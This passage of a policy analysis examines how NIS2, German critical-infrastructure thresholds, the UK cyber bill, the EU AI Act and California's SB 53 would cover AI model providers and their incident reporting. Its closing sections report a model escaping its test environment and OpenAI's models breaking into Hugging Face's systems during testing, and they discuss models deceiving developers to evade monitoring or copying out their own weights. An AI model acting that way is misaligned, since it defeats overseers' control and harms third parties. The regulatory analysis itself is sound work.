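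Article 2(2) covers some companies whatever their size. They include telecoms companies, trust service providers and companies that run the internet's address system. A smaller company can also be in scope for one of these reasons:

- It is the only provider in a member state of a service essential to society or the economy.
- Disruption of its service could seriously affect public safety, security or health.
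- Disruption could cause significant systemic risk.
- It has particular importance for its sector, for a region or country, or for other sectors that depend on it.

A small AI developer with many hospital customers might meet several of these conditions. But they apply only to "entities of a type referred to in Annex I or II", so a government can use them to disregard size but not to add a new kind of business. However, Article 5 allows member states to require a higher level of cybersecurity than NIS2 does, so Germany could probably cover model providers through its own statute.

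### Companies based in the United States or China

Most companies in scope answer to the member state where they are established. Cloud, data centre and managed service providers can serve the whole EU from one place, so Article 26 gives each of them a single home state, where it has its main establishment. That is the state where it mainly makes its decisions on managing cybersecurity risks. If it makes them outside the EU, its home state is where it carries out its cybersecurity operations. If that can't be determined, it is the state of its EU establishment with the most employees. An American provider with its whole security team in San Francisco, 200 employees in Dublin and 50 in Munich would answer to Ireland.

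A provider without an EU establishment must appoint a representative in one of the member states where it offers services, and that state then has jurisdiction. If it appoints nobody, any member state where it provides services may take legal action against it. A Chinese developer that sells access to its models from China has the same duties as an American one, although collecting a fine from a company with no European offices or assets would be difficult.

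Corporate structure also affects who must comply, because NIS2 places its duties on an "entity", meaning a single natural or legal person. Suppose an Irish subsidiary provides the service to European customers while its American parent trains the models and stores the weights. The subsidiary then has the duties, and the parent is legally one of its suppliers. The group would have a supervisor in Ireland, but one that might have no direct power over the servers that hold the weights.

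### German law

The German government's draft implementing NIS2 copied the cloud definition almost word for word, according to BvD, so the same arguments apply. If a model provider is a cloud company and Germany is its home state, it would be a "particularly important entity" under the BSI Act. The cybersecurity rules would also require it to protect its buildings, because NIS2 covers the physical security of digital infrastructure.

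Whether the provider also operates a critical installation is a separate question. The draft ordinance of the Bundesministerium des Innern recognises two critical services in information technology and telecommunications: voice and data transmission, and data storage and processing. The draft limits the second service to housing (providing space, power and cooling for customers' machines), IT hosting (running servers for customers) and trust services (such as electronic signatures), so processing data to answer a prompt is not enough by itself to qualify. Of the three, only hosting comes close to serving a model. The 2016 ordinance, which still applies, lists server farms and content delivery networks as hosting installations.

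A large cluster in Frankfurt that a cloud company rents to many customers could count as a server farm whether the customers use it for websites or AI models. It is less clear whether a cluster counts if a model provider owns it and runs only its own model on it. Hosting customers usually put their own data or programs on the server, whereas a model's users send a request and receive an answer. An authority could still argue for including the cluster because these users depend on someone else's servers to process their data. A cluster used only for training would not qualify on either reading because it doesn't provide a service to anyone.

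Under the draft, companies that operate an installation together are each responsible for the operator's duties, so an AI developer and a cloud company that jointly ran a cluster could not leave those duties to each other. But the CER Directive lets a member state identify an entity as critical only if the entity's infrastructure is on that state's territory. A cluster in Finland could therefore process every request from Germany without being a critical installation in Germany.

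### Four ways of supplying a model

A company that sells access to a model from its own servers is probably covered as a cloud provider. If it rents the building, the landlord is covered separately as a data centre provider. Coverage is least certain for a company that offers only a consumer chat application, which might count as a cloud provider, a search engine or neither.

When a large cloud company sells the same model, the cloud company is clearly covered. Whether the developer is also covered depends on its contract. If it only licenses the model and the cloud company runs it, the developer is a supplier and provides no cloud service itself. Anthropic also sells access directly, so it is probably covered anyway. A developer that sold only through cloud companies could stay outside NIS2, even if it kept the original weights on its own servers.

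An open-weight model is much harder to fit into NIS2, because a developer that publishes the weights does not give anyone access to a pool of computing resources. The website that distributes the weights may be a cloud service, and a company that runs the model for paying customers probably provides one. A hospital that runs the model in its own server room is already covered as a healthcare provider and must secure it along with its other software. None of these organisations is responsible for the model everywhere it runs.

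Extending NIS2 to the publisher of an open-weight model would not solve this problem, because the publisher does not control the copies. No single outage can stop all of them, so the case for regulating these models rests on the hazard argument. The EU AI Act does apply to the developer of a model with systemic risk, but applying it would not bring the copies back either.

A developer that trains models but doesn't sell them has no cloud customers, and its data centre is probably exempt because it is in-house. The developer might still count as a research organisation, which NIS2 defines as an entity whose "primary goal" is applied research or experimental development "with a view to exploiting the results" commercially. A start-up in Paris that plans to sell its model next year could meet this definition, but a non-profit institute that never intends to sell anything would not.

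Location matters more for a research organisation than for a cloud provider, because research organisations have no duty to appoint an EU representative. A similar start-up in California with no European establishment would therefore fall outside NIS2. European cybersecurity authorities would have no power over it, even if its model were more dangerous than any on the market.

### The British bill

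Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill amends the country's 2018 regulations and extends them to medium and large managed service providers, certain data centres and "critical suppliers", according to the law firm TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

The British legislation measures data centres by rated IT load, the electrical power available for computing equipment. Simmons & Simmons report that it also covers enterprise data centres, which serve their owner's business, but only above a higher threshold than the one for commercial data centres. A British data centre where an AI company trains its own models could therefore be in scope, whereas NIS2 would probably treat it as an exempt in-house facility.

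Regulators would decide which suppliers are critical, so they might be able to include a model provider that energy companies or hospitals depend on without first deciding whether it is a cloud company. Germany's draft ordinance has no comparable category for suppliers.

Members of Parliament have also asked whether the bill covers models directly. In February 2026, a minister told a Commons committee that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that the government dealt with AI risks mainly at the point of use, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records. In August, Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of relevant digital services. According to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), the aim was to find out whether the definition already included large language models and chatbots.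 A week later, the list included another Kidron amendment, to cover a data centre of any size if the communications regulator considered that an incident there could significantly affect the country.

The government then went further with its own amendment of 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government establish how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says a government clause from the same month, apparently the same one, would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a power would not depend on whether a model is a cloud service or whether its developer has a British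 office.

A House of Lords committee still found in November that the bill fell short and urged ministers to widen the scope of cybersecurity regulation (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider it again on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Even after it passes, much will depend on consultations and secondary legislation, and the law firm Baker McKenzie expects it to take full effect only by 2028 (*UK Cyber Security Bill*, 2026).

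## Thresholds for deciding which providers are covered

A village waterworks and Berlin's water company belong to the same category, but few people would put them under the same rules. Legislators separate them with a threshold, a measured quantity above which the duties begin. The choice of quantity affects which companies a law covers. A threshold based on the number of users covers companies with popular services, while one based on computing operations covers those with large training runs, and these may be different companies.

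### How the German method works

The umbrella act, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557 und zur Stärkung der Resilienz* (2026), sets a standard value of 500,000 residents supplied by one installation. The Bundesministerium des Innern turns this into usable numbers in its draft ordinance, in four steps:

1. Name a critical service, such as the supply of electricity.
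2. Name a category of installation that the service needs, such as a power station.
3. Choose a quantity to measure, such as capacity in megawatts.
4. Work out how much of that quantity 500,000 people need.

For electricity, the ministry assumes that each person uses 1,815 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 0.207 kilowatts over the year's 8,760 hours. For 500,000 people, that comes to roughly 104 megawatts. Power stations of 104 megawatts or more are therefore critical, while smaller ones normally aren't.

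Nobody knows how many servers a person "uses", so for server farms the ministry starts from the national total and takes the share that corresponds to 500,000 people in a population of 80 million:

- Physical servers: 1,600,000 × 500,000 / 80,000,000 = 10,000
- Virtual servers: 2,400,000 × 500,000 / 80,000,000 = 15,000

The fraction is 1/160 in both cases. Other thresholds in the same sector have different origins.

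| Installation | Measured quantity | Threshold | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server farm | Physical servers run for users | 10,000 | 1/160 of the national total |
| Server farm | Virtual servers run for users | 15,000 | 1/160 of the national total |
| Content delivery network | Terabytes delivered in a year | 75,000 | 1/160 of the national total, rounded up |
| Data centre rented to customers | Contracted power | 3.5 MW | No formula |
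| Internet access network | Subscriber lines | 100,000 | Telecommunications Act |
| Internet exchange point | Connected networks | 100 | Economic and regional importance |
| Landing station for undersea cables | Connected cables | 1 | No formula |

The ministry writes in its explanatory notes that experts set the values for this sector because converting technical figures into population figures would produce purely statistical results, with no bearing on how much people really depend on an installation. This seems inconsistent with the server formulas, which perform exactly this conversion.

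The ministry can also classify installations as critical without counting the people they serve. Power stations under contract to restart the grid after a blackout have a threshold of zero megawatts, because their importance depends little on their size. The umbrella act expressly allows categories of installation that are critical whatever their level of supply.

### A threshold for an "AI model service"

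If the ministry added a category called "AI model service", the critical service would be answering the public's requests with a general-purpose model, and the installation would be the servers that run the model. The threshold would be 500,000 if the ministry counted monthly users in Germany.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires OpenAI to publish user figures for the EU. For the six months to 30 September 2025, OpenAI reported an average of about 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function. Germany has a little under a fifth of the EU's population. If Germans used the function as much as other Europeans, it had about 22 million German users each month, more than forty times the threshold. The figure is over a year old and excludes people who used ChatGPT without searching, so the true margin was probably wider.

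The leading chat applications would therefore be critical on almost any version of this test. The threshold matters more for smaller companies. Few people would call a homework app with its own model critical infrastructure, but it would reach 500,000 German users with only about 2.7 million across the EU, if its users were spread in the same way.

Counting only direct users understates how many people depend on a provider that sells to businesses. A provider with 2,000 business customers might count as having 2,000 users, even if one of those customers were a health insurer that used the model to handle claims from ten million members.

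The ministry could count requests instead. If people and companies in Germany sent 80 billion requests a year (an invented figure), the threshold would be 1/160 of that, or 500 million. This would include the insurer's use, but the threshold would no longer represent 500,000 users, because the formula divides national use by the whole population, including people who never use AI. If only half the population used AI, 500 million requests would be the average use of 250,000 users.

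A fixed number of requests would also become outdated as use grows. The draft schedules an evaluation of the thresholds for March 2028 and then one every five years. If use doubled every year for five years, an unchanged threshold of 500 million requests would fall from 1/160 to 1/5,120 of national use, or the average use of about 15,600 residents. The ministry says it reviews the ordinance regularly anyway. AG KRITIS replies that officials repeatedly missed the evaluations that the old ordinance required every two years.

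Using the existing server threshold would avoid a new category but give odd results, because it counts a server full of AI chips the same as a modest web server. A server with eight AI chips of the kind Nvidia sold in 2023 draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 3.5 megawatts can power at most 350 of them. A landlord who rented out space for those 350 servers could be running a critical installation. A model provider with its own building would need 10,000 servers, drawing around 100 megawatts, and even then would be covered only if the authorities accepted that answering prompts is a form of hosting.

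Splitting the servers between sites would not help a provider avoid the threshold. In this sector, the draft adds together installations that are connected, serve a similar technical purpose and have common management, however far apart they are. But it excludes capacity that a company uses only for its own operations, even if it shares that capacity within a corporate group. Servers that run an unreleased model only for the developer's own researchers therefore add nothing to the total.

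### Fifteen months from crossing the line

An installation that reaches the threshold in one calendar year becomes critical on 1 April of the next, the day after the operator's deadline for calculating the previous year's figure. A provider that reached the threshold in January 2027 would become critical on 1 April 2028, almost 15 months later, while one that reached it in December 2027 would wait only three or four months.

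Rented data centres can remain uncovered for even longer, because only their contracted power on 30 June counts. A centre that reached 3.5 megawatts on 1 July 2027 would not meet the threshold until 30 June 2028. It would become critical in April 2029, 21 months after reaching 3.5 megawatts.

The provider then has another three months to register. If the exemption for IT operators did not extend to a new AI sector, the provider would have to analyse its risks starting nine months after registration and take protective measures starting ten months after. For the provider that crossed the threshold in January 2027, both duties could begin in the spring of 2029.

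An annual count suits waterworks, whose customers rarely double in a year, better than AI services, which can grow much faster. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had a million users worldwide within days. If ChatGPT had reached 500,000 German users that December, it would have become critical under the draft's rule in April 2023. If it had reached that number in January 2023, it would have become critical in April 2024, more than a year after the release of GPT-4. Providers can also release several models within a single measuring year, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

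The delay matters less for established providers because critical status belongs to the installation, so every later model on the same servers comes under the same duties without a new count. Under a transitional rule, any installation that reached its threshold in 2025 also becomes critical on the day the ordinance takes effect. The delay mainly benefits newcomers, including a company whose first model becomes popular quickly while its security team is still small.

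### Where the 500,000 comes from

The ministry derives the number from what emergency services can replace. As long as they can supply the people affected by an outage, the damage stays limited. Beyond that point, shortages begin, so the installations whose failure would exceed this capacity need special protection. The ministry bases its estimate on three examples:

- In November 2005, a power cut lasting several days in the Münsterland, a region in north-west Germany, affected up to 250,000 people. The federal disaster relief agency, the Technisches Hilfswerk (THW), used about 30% of all its available generators there and almost 60% of those able to feed the public grid. The ministry concludes that national and regional reserves together could supply at most 500,000 people.
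- One city of more than a million residents planned to keep selected power stations running during a wider blackout. They could supply about 500,000 people.
- The THW's mobile equipment can provide drinking water for 300,000 to 400,000 people. Aid organisations and the armed forces raise this to roughly 500,000.

The ministry assumes that cost, technology and organisation limit reserves to a similar size in every other sector. It also defends the use of thresholds, arguing that companies can check their own status against published numbers that apply equally to everyone, which spares officials from examining each installation.

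AG KRITIS calls the three examples anecdotes and wants a scientific study for each sector. It welcomes the publication of the formulas, which lets outsiders check the calculations for the first time, but objects that whether an installation counts as critical depends on its location. It gives the example of the part of Berlin's electricity network that saboteurs attacked in January 2026, which counts as critical because it belongs to a network serving a large city. An identical installation in nearby Potsdam would fall below the threshold, although its customers would suffer at least as much.

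That objection matters little for AI, since a model provider has no local supply area. The group's complaint that the method ignores substitutes and dependence between sectors matters far more. The reasoning behind the 500,000 figure does not apply to AI, because there is no public reserve of AI servers that the THW could take to a stricken region. If a model fails, the replacement is another company's model. Applied literally, the reasoning would give a threshold of zero. If competitors' spare capacity counted as the reserve, the threshold might be millions of users.

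AG KRITIS's *Kritisverordnung* (2026), in the Bundestag's lobby register, proposes basing thresholds on the available replacement capacity. This would suit AI better. If a provider had 20 million German users and its competitors could take on 5 million at short notice, an outage would leave 15 million without a service. However, competitors' spare capacity would be hard to establish because companies treat it as a trade secret and it changes from month to month.

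The umbrella act seems to require more than counting the people served. Section 5 requires the ministry to consider other sectors' dependence on the service, the length and effects of an outage, the operator's market share, the area affected and the availability of alternatives. The ministry could answer that it considers these factors when it sets a threshold and leaves them out only when measuring an installation, but its use of one standard value for almost every sector suggests that they had little influence. The act also requires the thresholds to take account of the national risk analyses. According to the Bundestag's *Resilienz kritischer Einrichtungen* (2026), the government reported on the first of these only in October, months after the draft.

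Politicians have argued mostly about the level of the threshold. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, wanted to lower it to 150,000 and regretted that the Bundestag refused. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, opposed a quick reduction, arguing that covering more companies doesn't automatically improve security. At 150,000, the server formulas would give 3,000 physical or 4,500 virtual machines. The lower threshold wouldn't affect a chat application with 22 million German users, but it could cover many small ones.

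### Designating a single installation

Section 5(3) of the umbrella act lets the interior ministry override its own thresholds. The ministry can declare an installation critical if it matters to a critical service but does not meet the ordinance's conditions. It can also exempt an installation that meets the conditions but doesn't matter to the service. The power applies where a federal authority is responsible for the service, as the BSI is for data storage and processing. The authority may propose a case, and the interior ministry must agree the decision with the ministry that oversees the authority. The civil protection office then informs the operator and asks it to register.

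In these decisions, the ministry applies the act's full list of criteria, including dependence on the service and the availability of alternatives. It could therefore designate the servers of a small provider whose model several hospital groups use for urgent work, or exempt a popular homework app. It also wouldn't have to wait until April, because that date comes from the ordinance.

The ministry can designate an installation under section 5(3) only if it contributes to a critical service in one of the act's ten sectors, so the ministry would first have to show that answering prompts counts as data storage and processing. Section 5(3) doesn't cover a model that only its developer uses, however dangerous, because the model supplies nobody else. Individual decisions also take staff time and can lead to lawsuits, especially when the ministry designates one company but not its competitor.

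In January 2026, a Bundestag committee added a further route that would let the states designate installations under criteria set by a federal ordinance. It covers only services that state authorities supervise, so it would be of little use for covering model providers.

### Company size, computing power and revenue

Other laws set thresholds based on measurements of the company or the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests regulating companies according to what they spend on AI research or computing.

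| Test | What it measures | Whom it catches | How a company could stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German draft | People supplied, or a technical substitute | Popular services | Sell through other companies' products |
| NIS2 | Staff, turnover and balance sheet | Most established firms in listed sectors | Keep a small staff and rent the rest |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations in training | Developers of large models | Train smaller models on a large model's answers |
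| California | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties | The richest developers | Live on investors' money |
| Carnegie proposal | Spending on AI research or computing | Companies working at the frontier | Move spending to partners or relabel it |

NIS2 normally applies to companies with at least 50 employees, or with more than €10 million in both turnover and balance sheet total. Size is a reasonable sign that a company can afford a security team, but very weak evidence of how important or dangerous its work is. In September 2024, Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with ten employees and no product, raised $1 billion. A European company in that position would count as small under the financial test because it would have no turnover. NIS2's rules on corporate groups would stop a large developer from avoiding coverage through a tiny subsidiary, but they would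 not cover a company that really is small and has a very capable model.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. For a conventional language model, engineers estimate the operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

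Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, which is its greatest advantage as a measure. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. The model may have no users at that point. But the Act's duties depend on the company placing the model on the EU market, so a model used only inside the company can escape most of them.

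Training computation is only a rough guide to a model's danger. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the Chinese company's fame in early 2025, used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computation. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

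The Act partly corrects for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold. The criteria include the model's size and training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its results in capability tests and its number of users. The Act presumes a wide reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This resembles section 5(3) in Germany, but the Commission can also consider what the model can do. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

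California sets its computing threshold ten times higher and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Its strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York adopted the same revenue figure when it amended its own law. The revenue test spares universities and small firms the paperwork, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. Revenue rises only after a product succeeds, so this test has a delay much like the German one.

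### Regulating the company by its spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves, including how it guards its weights and what it does with unreleased models. A rule based on a single finished model addresses this behavior poorly, because a company may have dozens of experimental versions, and a thief who enters its network may be able to take any of them. A threshold based on company spending would also stay useful when training methods change, as long as frontier work remains expensive, and it would not cover academics who train an unusual model on a modest budget.

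The German draft contains a spending threshold, though not for AI. Facilities that develop new prescription medicines count as critical if they invest at least €61.36 million a year in research and development. The ministry calculates this figure by multiplying an average turnover of €767 per person by 500,000 people and by the 16% that drug companies put back into research. A facility could meet the threshold before it has supplied any patients, which suggests that KRITIS rules can apply to products not yet in use. However, the ministry's concern is the future supply of medicines, not the danger of the research.

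Applying the same formula to AI would set the threshold too low to single out frontier developers. If, for illustration, AI turnover were €60 per resident and half of it were reinvested, the threshold would be €60 × 500,000 × 0.5, or €15 million. Many ordinary software companies spend that much, while frontier developers spend billions. A legislator who wanted to cover only frontier developers would have to choose a much higher figure directly and adjust it as costs changed.

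A spending test can also misclassify companies. A large carmaker might qualify through its work on self-driving cars unless the law defined AI research narrowly, and the test would miss a dangerous model that was cheap to develop. The law would also have to count computing time that a cloud company gives a developer in exchange for shares. Otherwise, developers could stay under the threshold by paying with shares instead of cash. Accountants can track most of this spending within a corporate group, but partnerships between independent companies are harder because each may record only part of the cost.

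### Matching the threshold to the kind of criticality

Officials should measure supply-based criticality by how many people would be left without a usable substitute. User numbers are a tolerable first approximation if officials update them at least quarterly and include the people served by a provider's business customers. The German threshold would easily cover the largest chat applications. Section 5(3) is a better way than a lower threshold to cover the few small providers that hospitals or power companies might rely on.

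Judging criticality by hazard requires measuring what a model can do, and people disagree about whether reliable tests exist yet. Training computation is a useful trigger for testing because the developer knows it in advance and an official can check it against records of chip use. But computation alone should not determine which providers are covered, as DeepSeek-V3 shows, so an authority also needs the power to designate a model trained with less computation based on its test results.

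The spending test suits duties that must be in place before anyone knows how capable the next model will be, above all protecting weights and research systems, because a company can't build secure facilities in the two weeks after a training run crosses a threshold. Company size is a poor measure of either kind of criticality, but it is adequate for requiring the ordinary cybersecurity that any firm with 50 employees and paying customers should have.

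## Reporting incidents

A provider that crosses a threshold must report serious incidents to an authority, but laws differ on what counts as one. Infrastructure laws mostly cover damage to data or services, while AI laws mostly cover deaths, injuries and large-scale destruction. Some of the events people fear most from frontier AI fit neither category.

### What NIS2 requires

According to ENISA's summary, NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of a digital service. An outage compromises availability, stealing a file compromises its confidentiality, and secretly altering a file compromises its integrity.

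The European Union's *NIS 2 directive* (2022) requires companies to report only significant incidents. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to others. A company must therefore report a dangerous intruder even if it catches the intruder before any damage occurs.

The reports follow a fixed sequence:

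1. Within 24 hours, the company sends an early warning. It indicates whether the company suspects a crime or other malicious act, and whether other countries could be affected.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces of the attacker.
3. Within one month of that notification, it sends a final report on the likely cause, the damage and the countermeasures. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

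The 24-hour and 72-hour periods both start when the company becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission interprets this as the moment when, after an initial assessment, the company is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. If a provider notices strange traffic on Monday and becomes reasonably certain at noon on Wednesday, its early warning is due by noon on Thursday. The company must make the assessment "in a timely manner" but has no fixed deadline for it, so a slow assessment delays every report.

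The reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or to the supervising authority. In Germany, the BSI and the BBK run a joint reporting office. A cloud company reports in its home state, so a provider based in Ireland would report there even if all the affected users were German. The response team should reply within 24 hours where possible, and must give technical advice if the company asks. Where appropriate, the company must also tell its customers.

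Reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability. Authorities must protect the company's commercial interests when they pass the information to other countries. They can inform the public if disclosure is in the public interest, but they must consult the company first.

### The numbers for cloud services

"Severe" and "considerable" are open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) replaces these words with a list of criteria for cloud companies, data centres, managed service providers, search engines and several other digital businesses. An incident that meets any one of the criteria is significant. For a model provider that counts as a research organisation, only the general definition applies.

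**Downtime** is the simplest criterion. A cloud company must report if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, not counting scheduled maintenance.

The number of **affected users** matters when the service still works but is considerably slower than usual or lacks some functions. The company must report the problem if it lasts more than an hour and affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller. The threshold is therefore 1 million for any service with more than 20 million EU users. ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million, so a slowdown affecting just under 1% of them would be enough.

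Providers must count both a business customer and the people who use the service through it. If a health insurer's staff use a model to handle claims, the provider counts the staff but not the insurer's members, because the members never use the service themselves.

Financial loss makes an incident reportable if it exceeds €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. The €500,000 threshold therefore applies to every company with a turnover above €10 million. The loss includes lost revenue, overtime, compensation, legal advice and forensic work, but not fines or later upgrades. A company with €10 billion in annual revenue earns about €1.1 million an hour, so an outage that stopped all its income would pass the threshold in under half an hour. Monthly subscribers keep paying during an outage, so the loss would build up more slowly.

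An incident is significant if it leads, or could lead, to the theft of trade secrets, whatever their value. EU law defines a trade secret as secret information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished model weights fit this definition well, but published weights don't because anyone can download them.

Other criteria cover incidents that could kill someone or seriously damage their health, and malicious attacks on the data used to provide the service. Smaller incidents count as one if they happen at least twice in six months, appear to have the same cause and together exceed the financial limit. A provider whose servers fail for 20 minutes every few weeks could therefore have to report those failures.

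These limits are low for a large AI company, and the strictest of them concern outages. They could also have a perverse effect. A provider that suddenly withdrew a misbehaving model would probably have to report the interruption once it had affected enough users for an hour, because it would not be scheduled maintenance, but the provider might have no duty to report the misbehaviour itself.

### Reporting rules written for AI

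The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
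- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition, unlike the one in NIS2, requires the harm to have happened. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for a first report. Signatories have two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The code expressly counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, including cases where a model copies itself out. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

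California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The law firm O’Melveny lists them as:

- unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if it results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring

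Catastrophic risks are those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. California's act gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform a suitable authority, such as the police.

New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting requirements (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered the theft or escape of model weights even if no one was injured, as long as the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

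The table compares the European and Californian rules with the federal American rules for infrastructure, which are not yet in force.

| Rules | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Actual or possible disruption, loss or damage to others | 24 hours | National response team or authority | Confidential, with disclosure in the public interest |
| EU AI Act | Actual serious harm | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets |
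| EU code of practice | The same harms and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Injury, catastrophe or deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for imminent danger | Exempt from public records requests |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Substantial loss of data or service, or serious effects on safety | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Exempt from freedom of information requests |

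### A six-hour outage

Suppose a provider's programming interface and chat application both fail for six hours. If the interface is a cloud service, the provider must report the outage under NIS2 because it lasted more than 30 minutes. If the chat application counts as an online search engine, the provider must report any outage, however short, that affects more than 5% or 1 million of the application's EU users.

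The AI laws would almost certainly not apply to a six-hour chatbot outage. The outage might disrupt a hospital, but the AI Act requires the disruption to be irreversible, and it rarely would be. California's law would not cover the outage either, because it does not require providers to report loss of service. Leaving outages to a network security office seems sensible, because it is better placed than an AI safety regulator to deal with failed servers.

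### Stolen weights

NIS2 covers the theft of model weights from a cloud provider in two ways. The weights are a trade secret, and if the provider uses them to serve customers, stealing them also compromises data related to the service. The provider must send an early warning within a day, even if customers notice nothing.

The first criterion might not apply because of the company's structure. The Commission's regulation covers trade secrets "of the relevant entity", which may be only an Irish subsidiary. If a thief copies the weights from its American parent, the stolen secret is the parent's, so the subsidiary could argue that it has nothing to report. The authority could respond that the subsidiary's service runs on the same weights, but that argument relies on a less explicit criterion.

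Under the AI Act alone, the theft of a model's weights is not a serious incident until someone uses them to cause harm. But the code of practice requires signatories to report the theft within five days.

California's law requires a developer to report the theft of a model only if the theft results in death or injury. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and the developer may be unable to connect the injury with the theft. The authorities need to know much earlier, while they can still warn other developers about the thief's methods or prepare for misuse of the model. For model theft, the general cybersecurity rules are therefore better than California's frontier AI law.

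### A model outside its test environment

The NIS2 definition of an incident doesn't require a human attacker, so it could cover a model that reaches other machines while its developer is testing it in an isolated environment. If the model reads or changes data on machines that were closed to it, it compromises the confidentiality or integrity of that data. The case for calling the event an incident is weaker if the model only uses access that its developer left open by mistake.

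It is harder to decide whether the incident is significant. The Commission's regulation covers "suspectedly malicious" access that could severely disrupt operations, and access by a model optimising for a high test score is not obviously malicious. The criteria on compromised data apply only to data related to the service, which a research network may not hold. The most likely reason to report is financial, because forensic work, lawyers and overtime can easily cost €500,000. The duty to report would then depend on the cost of the investigation, which is a poor measure of how dangerous the model's behaviour was.

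If a developer's model breaks into another company's systems, that company may have to report the intrusion, but the developer might not. Article 23 of NIS2 treats considerable damage to others as grounds for reporting. However, the Commission's regulation describes its criteria as exhaustive, and they cover death and damage to health among outsiders but not damage to another company's property. Member states can set stricter rules.

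The code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cyberattack involving their models. The AI Act generally excludes testing before a model reaches the market. Signatories have agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, so they should probably report an attack that happens during testing, but a developer that hasn't signed could argue that the Act doesn't apply yet.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, California said the event did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody had died or been injured. The law's reporting trigger for deception by a model requires no injury, but it excludes deception in evaluations designed to produce it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports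 that this exclusion covered the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. One could reply that OpenAI had designed a test of hacking, not deception, but the trigger would still require the model to have deceived its developer.

California has another source of information on such behaviour. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. An escape might appear in the summary, but too late for an emergency warning.

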